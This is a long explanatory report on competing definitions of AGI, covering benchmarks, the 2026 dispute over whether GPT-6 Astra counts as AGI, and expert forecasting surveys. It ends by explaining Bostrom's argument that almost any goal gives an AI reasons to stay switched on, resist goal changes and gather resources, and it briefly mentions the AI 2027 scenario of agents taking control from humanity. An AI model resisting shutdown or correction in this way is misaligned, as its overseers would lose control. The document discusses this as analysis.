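Brand and Burnham concluded that neither test measures what its name suggests. Both consist of tidy, self-contained tasks, while an employee has to find out what the task is, search through messy files and remember what the company decided last month. Brand and Burnham expected high scores to mean that people would delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs would disappear. APEX-Agents, which tests models on the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, includes irrelevant files to make the tasks messier,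 and the best model at the time scored 30%.

Epoch AI, which published their comparison, later tried models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but its tests are closer to the charter's "highly autonomous" than GDPval is, because the models have to gather the context themselves.

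Researchers also disagree about which work is valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. They argue that many tasks don't justify the price of the best models, so a test should cover the fields where those models will make the most difference. Their test, GDPx, leaves out government and property and includes chip design, financial trading and AI research. GDPval's choice of fields is closer to the charter because it counts what people earn now, while GDPx's is more useful to someone deciding where to sell an expensive model. A company could honestly describe either test as measuring economic value.

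### Whether the definition chose the products

OpenAI appears to be following its charter by moving its products towards paid work. In 2026 the company cancelled Sora, its video generator, and rebuilt ChatGPT around Codex, its programming agent. In September it presented GPT-6 Astra as a model for "the most demanding professional work".

Brockman gave a different reason for dropping Sora in his interview with Stratechery. He said OpenAI was so "compute bottlenecked" that it had to concentrate on projects that support each other, and that it couldn't give priority to entertainment. A shortage of computing power explains why OpenAI had to drop something, but not why it kept the agents and dropped the videos. Brockman attributed that choice to OpenAI's mission, but revenue would favour it too, since businesses pay for programming and office work. His interviewer doubted that many consumers would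 pay to be more productive.

The timing suggests that the definition was not the cause. OpenAI's wording was the same in 2018, when it was training agents to play *Dota 2*, in 2024, when it introduced Sora, and in 2026, when it cancelled Sora. OpenAI had even justified Sora by calling the ability to simulate the real world an important milestone on the way to AGI. A goal that can justify both starting a project and ending it gives little guidance on which to do. Meanwhile, the amount of computing power agents needed had changed, as had the amount customers would pay for them.

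Brockman also doesn't seem to treat paid work as the aim. He called productivity "too narrow of a box" and spoke most proudly about health, where he said 300 million people a week bring questions to ChatGPT. Few of them would otherwise have paid an expert for an answer, which means much of that benefit would barely show up in a test based on wages.

There is stronger evidence that the definition shaped what OpenAI measures. It came seven years before GDPval, and the GDPval paper's title repeats the phrase "economically valuable". But Patwardhan and colleagues justify the test differently, arguing that statistics on jobs and growth lag years behind a new technology, so economists need an earlier signal. OpenAI also used the test to identify specific improvements, such as training models to inspect their documents before handing them over. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was almost double GPT-5's, which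 may partly reflect such training, although general progress could have produced much of the gain.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic suggests that customers influenced what the companies built more than the wording of their definitions did. Amodei's definition is about scientific genius and doesn't mention pay, but a Claude model led GDPval when OpenAI launched it, and Claude models have held most of the records on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes alongside large software migrations, the kind of work a business would pay for. Brockman granted that there was "some truth" in the charge that OpenAI had been late to agents, even though it had defined AGI as highly autonomous work.

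## One model judged by rival definitions: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In the first week of September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both linked GPT-6 Astra with the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize, which had just given the model a near-perfect score, would not call it AGI. The dispute was about what a model would have to do to count as AGI, since hardly anyone questioned Astra's test results. Most of the competing definitions were older than the model.

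### What was said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

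Somebody at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied, without saying yes, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes his answer from The New Stack, a technology news site.

Some headlines were less careful. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives his hedge only further down. Axios' headline attributes the "AGI era" to OpenAI, although Brockman, the company's president, was giving a personal opinion at a company event. He was more cautious in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, where he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. AGI Society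 credits "I do think we're there" to this interview, but the published transcript doesn't contain it. OpenAI itself did not declare that AGI had arrived. Its launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

It is also unclear what Brockman meant by AGI. The Next Web reports that he used the charter's definition, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". Those words come from a 2023 post by Sam Altman, while the charter defines AGI in terms of paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to and what the systems must be smarter at (Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)). Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

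Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. He was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Huang's company, Nvidia, supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he gave no definition or evidence that others could use to check it.

Huang had already said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had been achieved. That time, the test was whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this test to Huang, but Fortune (2026) had reported in March that Fridman proposed it. Huang didn't mention the test in September. Nobody had shown that Astra could pass it, and an analyst Roytburg interviewed called the idea "a hypothetical".

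ARC Prize gave the clearest reasons for its position. It called Astra meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games cover only a small part of that because they have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's launch announcement included praise from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

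### Astra under each definition

The verdict on Astra depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main evidence | Not tested or not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in Turing's game | Very probably | Earlier GPT models passed | Astra itself |
| Reaching goals in many environments | No verdict possible | High scores in games and computer use | The formula has no threshold and nobody can calculate it |
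| Broad ability from predicting text | Yes, but so did models in 2023 | Astra can attempt almost any task put in words | What result would count as failing |
| Solving hard problems | Yes in mathematics, but there is no overall threshold | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems that somebody has to find before solving |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of game levels | Skills outside small games, and what Astra knew beforehand |
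| Matching a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Probably not | GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories | All ten scores for Astra |
| Beating the median person on DeepMind's ten faculties | Unknown | No full set of tests exists | Everything, including the human comparison |
| Outperforming people at most paid work | No | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Physical work and whole jobs |
| Exceeding Nobel winners in most fields, and working alone for weeks | Not shown | Help with two results on prime numbers | Most other sciences |

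Astra has not passed a direct test with a stated threshold for any of these definitions. Turing's game comes closest. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the volunteers took it for the human 73% of the time. Astra could probably do the same, though it would have to hide its skill at mathematics. AGI Society also relied on earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

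Some of the disagreement is about whether speed matters. Ben Goertzel, who helped to name AGI, expressed doubt about Astra, telling Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under OpenAI's charter, however, doing the same work faster would count in Astra's favour.

Memory affects more of the verdicts than any other issue. Hendrycks and colleagues treat saved notes as a workaround for a missing memory. Brockman thinks it hardly matters whether a system remembers by changing its network or by writing in a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He told Stratechery that scratchpads had worked far better than OpenAI expected two years earlier. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra depend on much the same issue.

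Brockman's position is reasonable for someone choosing a product, because a user cares only whether the system remembers. But keeping a game's rules in a scratchpad for an afternoon is weak evidence that a model could build up years of experience in a job. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the published office-work tests run long enough to measure that.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look for signs of AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If investors believed forecasts of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Actual rates are far lower, and Astra hardly moved them. This tests what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so it is weak evidence of Astra's abilities. Investors could think that a model is as capable as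 a person and still expect companies to take decades to use it well. Halperin also described spending three hours supervising Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI published its most famous result of that month, a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then wrote it out in the form that the computer checked. AGI Society, which published its comparison on 10 September, warned against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. The proof is strong evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it would support a claim that Astra is AGI only if Astra could have found it too.

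### The Marcus-Brundage test

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to a test he had helped write almost two years earlier. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

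The tasks get harder:

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
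- Four would stretch the most able people alive: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system that did everything expected of an ordinary adult and an expert would complete only six of the ten. To reach the eight needed to pass, it would also have to complete two of the last four, which very few people could do. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, though passing would be impressive.

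After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks, according to a copy of his comments in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums. He may be too strict, but the bet leaves the decision to a panel that both men must accept, and the panel may take months.

Astra has produced relevant evidence on at least two tasks. It learned ARC Prize's games quickly, but those are small puzzles in which nothing moves between turns, and the bet requires "almost any new video game". It also converted the Navier–Stokes proof, but one success is not enough, even on a very hard proof. After a mathematician raised concerns about that task, Marcus and Brundage had already clarified that a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

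The bet also differs slightly from the question about Astra. It is about whether "AI systems" can do the tasks, and it allows some tailoring, with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each. The rules exclude a collection of ten completely separate systems, but not a small family of related ones. The judges could therefore count the Navier–Stokes proof as a discovery in Brundage's favour, even though it shows little about Astra.

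### Who moved the goalposts

The consultancy Forrester gave one of the few positive verdicts based on a written definition. In August 2025, it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded that Astra had reached that stage.

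Writing the criteria down a year in advance was good practice, but the first stage is very easy to reach. It requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester itself acknowledges that Astra's learning ends with each session and that it collaborates poorly. Forrester also conflates two of ARC Prize's experiments. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% and wrote its own software libraries to solve the games, but Astra wrote the libraries in a separate test that let it run code.

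Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write the ten-ability definition and then turning to a harder list of tasks. The dates don't support this, since the bet is about ten months older than the definition. Marcus had made the opposite accusation before Astra came out. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argued that others had weakened the term AGI by treating broad performance on benchmarks as enough, when early researchers had stressed open-ended learning.

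Neither side can show how far anyone has moved the goalposts, because researchers never agreed on a test. Marcus is right that Goertzel and others emphasised learning, but researchers also proposed many different tests, including Goertzel's own, in which a robot has to earn a university degree alongside human students. It is more useful to ask whether somebody fixed each definition before seeing the results, as Forrester, Marcus and Brundage all did.

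### Who may write and change the definition

Three months before Astra, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposed a systematic way to judge such claims in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The method sorts definitions into five families: performance at tasks, economic substitution, levels of capability, psychological profiles and efficient learning. A sixth position refuses to define AGI at all. Each family gets a rating of low, partial or high on five questions:

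1. Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed beforehand?
3. Does it state how much autonomy a system needs?
4. Does it specify the standard, such as the median adult or an expert?
5. Does it keep the same meaning over time?

Aguilera Briones then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones does not score the answers, because a company with an interest in a definition may still have written a good one.

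The paper applies the method to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the performance family of definitions supported the claim. The levels, psychological and learning families did not, and the economic family gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper rated the performance family low for breadth and for its standard of comparison, because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans. The easiest definition to satisfy was therefore also among the least suitable for settling an argument. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these results are not judgments of Astra.

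The paper acknowledges that one author chose the definitions, set the criteria and did all the scoring. Nobody has yet checked whether a second person would give the same marks. At least one of the reasons given for a mark looks wrong. OpenAI's charter gets only "partial" for autonomy on the grounds that it doesn't state its position, but its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". A second scorer would probably have noticed this error, though "partial" may still be the right mark because the charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be.

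The questions about authority are useful even without the scores. Huang's claim fails all of them because there was no definition for anyone to certify or revise. ARC Prize writes, runs and revises its own test, but it publishes the changes, and it switched to a different human baseline before any model came close to the old one. The Marcus-Brundage bet has the best arrangement. Marcus and Brundage started from opposite expectations, agreed to let other people judge, and labelled their later clarifications. They also removed most of the financial incentive by promising to donate the same amounts whoever wins.

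Aguilera Briones points out that a definition suited to settling arguments may not suit other purposes. A regulator who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, but a court deciding who owns a technology should not.

### Whether to drop the term

Several researchers think the term "AGI" does harm that a better definition wouldn't fix. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that it creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use the same word assume they share a goal. They also described a "goal lottery", in which luck and money decide what researchers pursue, and "generality debt", in which a company puts off deciding what its system is for by promising that it will do everything. They wanted researchers to state specific goals, pursue several different ones and let more people help choose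 them. September's dispute is a good example of the illusion of consensus, because Brockman, Huang and Forrester all agreed in some form that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but only Forrester specified what it meant by the term.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argued that no level of AI ability would change the world as suddenly as the first atomic bomb changed its military situation, because businesses and governments take years to adopt a technology. An announcement of AGI would therefore give nobody a reason to act differently. What happened after Astra's launch mostly supports them. But their conclusion fails if someone makes something depend on the word "AGI", as OpenAI and Microsoft did until April 2026.

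Hanna and Bender object that the promise of AGI lets politicians put off paying for housing or cutting emissions, on the grounds that a machine will soon fix homelessness or the climate. They add that such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They recommend asking which social problem a person who promises AGI is trying to cover up. This is a good question to ask about a budget, but a politician could make the same excuse with "powerful AI" or "superintelligence", so dropping the term "AGI" would not achieve much.

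Others would replace it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argue that people aren't general either, since evolution fitted them for a narrow range of tasks. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also handle tasks that people can't do. This goal doesn't treat human abilities as the limit, and it emphasizes learning, much as Chollet does. But somebody still has to decide what is "important", the same problem Johnson found in OpenAI's "economically valuable".

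The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the vague term, replying that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from afar. Someone leaving Edinburgh for London can head south without choosing a street. Similarly, researchers around 2002 could agree to build something broader than a chess program without settling what would count as success, and the name helped them find each other.

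The defence gets weaker as systems improve, because the differences between definitions matter more near the goal. Hendrycks's definition favours giving Astra a lasting memory, OpenAI's charter favours making it more reliable at office work, and Chollet's definition favours training it to learn from less data. OpenAI could now do any of these, but an engineer can't tell from the word "AGI" which to do first.

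## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to choose which of these definitions to use. The latest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The standard is people's performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if workers get better tools. In the survey, run in April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI's arrival in 2050.

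The institute asked its panellists to estimate the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, rather than asking directly when it would exist. They then estimated the year of that agreement, assuming it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance, so the experts' median year of 2050 leaves out a 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including that possibility, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, although this is a rough figure because it combines medians from separate answers. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

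A vote gives the question a clear answer, but it also makes the question partly about opinion, like Turing's forecast of how people would talk about machines. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 should give a later year if they think their colleagues will take a decade to accept that it has arrived.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The most widely cited dates come from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The team offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those reached. The team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

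The researchers described human-level AI in two ways and put each description to a different random group:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that this is true of every occupation.

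In both versions, people were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

This makes little sense if a job is just a collection of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation could not come later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's forecasts can't both be right on that reading. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away.

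Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question was conditional on science continuing without major disruption. Some people may have thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. Others may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before predicting when all jobs would be automated, respondents had to predict when AI would automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. "Every task" also includes the tasks in the hardest job, but respondents could more easily overlook that job if nobody had asked them about it. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, although programming has since become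 one of the things AI does best. Those answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of work like their own.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

The format of the question moved the dates as well. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before anyone had fitted curves to them:

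| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability gave it a 50% chance only within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 and 34 years. They couldn't tell which question format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined forecast of 2047.

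The 2116 estimate also combines sharply divided views. Adamczewski found that for dates around 2080 to 2100, one large group of respondents thought full automation almost certain to have happened and another thought it almost certain not to have, so an average of the two describes hardly anyone's view. Under the original method, the estimated chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents put it extremely far off.

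Adamczewski preferred to treat the two questions as versions of the same question and combine the answers, which gives a median of 2073. That is reasonable if respondents understood both questions the same way, but if half were thinking about desk work and half about plumbing, the combined median isn't a forecast for either kind of work.

### How much the threshold matters

In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecasts, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the median forecast. This isolates the effect of a stricter threshold better than a comparison between surveys, because the respondents,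 the date and the rest of the question stayed the same.

The experts on the 2026 panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, three years later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave for HLMI. The panel's definition allows AGI to skip a tenth of the tasks, leave out physical work and cost five times as much as a person. On their own, these allowances should have led to a much earlier date. But the definition is stricter in other ways, since the system has to be on sale and a majority of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. The respondents also differed, which may matter more than the wording.

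Similar names can also stand for different targets. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people about "high-level machine intelligence", which only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median forecast was 2040, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses almost the same name for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, and its forecasters' median was 2030. The definition is unlikely to explain the whole 17-year difference from Grace's survey, because anyone could enter the forecasting exercise, and it probably attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

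Human-level work by AI is close if the threshold is low enough. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers of how well AI did text-based tasks from their jobs. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", far below the standard of beating every human worker.

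### Targets outside the surveys

The forecasting site Metaculus lists specific tests in its AGI questions so that a moderator can settle them. The weaker question requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American school exam, and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, high scores on MMLU and on a set of programming problems, and the ability to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

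In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They expect Metaculus questions to produce earlier dates than surveys do, because any definition specific enough to check is narrower than most people's idea of AGI.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into economic growth ten times as fast. If the world economy grew by 30% a year instead of 3%, it would double in under three years instead of about 23. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. But Cotra's model estimates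 when developers will be able to afford roughly as much computing as a brain-like system would need, and assumes that this is enough to produce transformative AI, without predicting growth.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a much narrower milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes the scenario's ending, in which superhuman agents are able to take control from humanity. The coder matters because, in the scenario, it speeds up the research that produces all later advances. A co-author explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the team had since changed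 its estimate of how large it already was at the start of the story.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows how differently these targets treat the same event:

| Target | What the proof contributed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem (a milestone in Grace's survey) | Met it | Nothing |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Mathematics far beyond the school exam | One system that passes all the other tests too |
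| Metaculus, stronger question | Nothing | Among other things, the model car |
| HLMI | One very hard task | Every other task, such as wiring a house |
| Transformative AI | Nothing directly | A huge rise in economic growth |
| Superhuman coder | Nothing directly | Programming for AI research, done quickly and cheaply |

### What definitions leave unexplained

Sarma and colleagues concluded that definitions account for some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies use it widely, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become much more productive, though software spreads faster.

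The three events need not come in that order. The 2026 panel's experts gave about a 70% chance that AI will have affected society at least as much as electricity by 2040. They gave only a 25% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, will arrive by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Many of them must therefore expect enormous social change from systems that fall short of AGI.

The RAND report, drafted mostly by language models, shows how easily definitions get mixed up. It describes full automation of labour as requiring deployment, although respondents to Grace's survey were told to ignore adoption. It also attributes Müller and Bostrom's easier version of HLMI to that survey. Both mistakes make the 69-year gap look more sensible than it is.

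The report's main conclusion is well supported, because people disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same format. About one in seven of Grace's respondents put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and about one in seven put it at 95% or more. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

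Some of the disagreement between forecasts comes from different views about what test results imply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference is how much they expect better benchmark scores to change the wider world. In Epoch's data, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the next year's results about as well as people who expected it later. A good record of predicting benchmark results therefore doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

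### How the forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many smaller predictions can now be checked. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything the executives promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

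Both benchmark scores and business results beat forecasts. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. A percentage and a sum of money are hard to compare, so it is fairer to compare how early each prediction came true. The revenue prediction came true at least five months early, and the FrontierMath prediction at least nine months early, since a model had solved 38% of even the hardest level by March.

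Other evidence is mixed. AI Futures Project found that its forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were far less accurate in predicting scores on a benchmark of hard programming problems. They expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 got 33% on one set of questions soon after the survey closed. Forecasters don't seem to be consistently worse at one kind of prediction. Their accuracy depended heavily on who they were and how far ahead they looked.

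Definitions explain very little of these errors, because a benchmark score or a company's revenue leaves much less room for interpretation than AGI does. Epoch corrected many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, and the programming benchmark regularly changes its questions, but these changes only slightly altered what was being forecast. Grace's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes within 27 years, by about 2050, and AI did it in three. Ambiguity in the question doesn't come close to explaining that difference.

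The AI companies' own predictions are harder to score because many are about "powerful AI" or AGI, and people would probably disagree about whether either had arrived, as they did over GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether forecasts change plans

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at a steady rate. The chip industry built its shared plans around this rate, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind would lose to its rivals. But engineers could aim for the number in Moore's law, whereas they can't work out what to build from a date for AGI.

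The evidence that AGI forecasts affect investment is much weaker. The largest technology companies plan to spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues treat as an implicit forecast. They also point out that the companies making the boldest predictions are often the ones spending the money. A prediction could therefore lead to spending, or a company could predict rapid progress to justify spending it had already planned. A company might also invest only because it fears a rival. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asserts that whoever sets the criterion for AGI moves company valuations, but it does not measure this effect.

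Laboratory plans offer a closer link between forecasts and company decisions. OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. This is both a forecast and a goal, and the company can direct staff and computing power towards it. But the date came from OpenAI's own leaders and concerns one kind of work, so it provides little evidence about whether outside forecasts of AGI influence anyone.

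Definitions seem to affect which forecasts spread. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing Grace's survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six gave only the HLMI date. The sample is small, but a minister or investor who relied on such papers would usually have read that researchers expected machines to surpass people by 2047, without learning that the same survey also produced a forecast of 2116.

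## Whether another definition would change safety priorities

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity starts by defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Safety researchers may be preparing for the wrong danger if the argument fails without that definition. Even if it holds under another definition, the change could affect what they test first.

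### The classic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is.
2. Almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, after the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.
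3. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, to protect the goal from changes and to gain resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off.
4. A system far more intelligent than people could do all this even if they tried to stop it.

If somebody builds such a system with a goal that leaves out human welfare, people could die simply because they are in the way. Bostrom's example is an AI built to make paperclips that turns the whole world into them.

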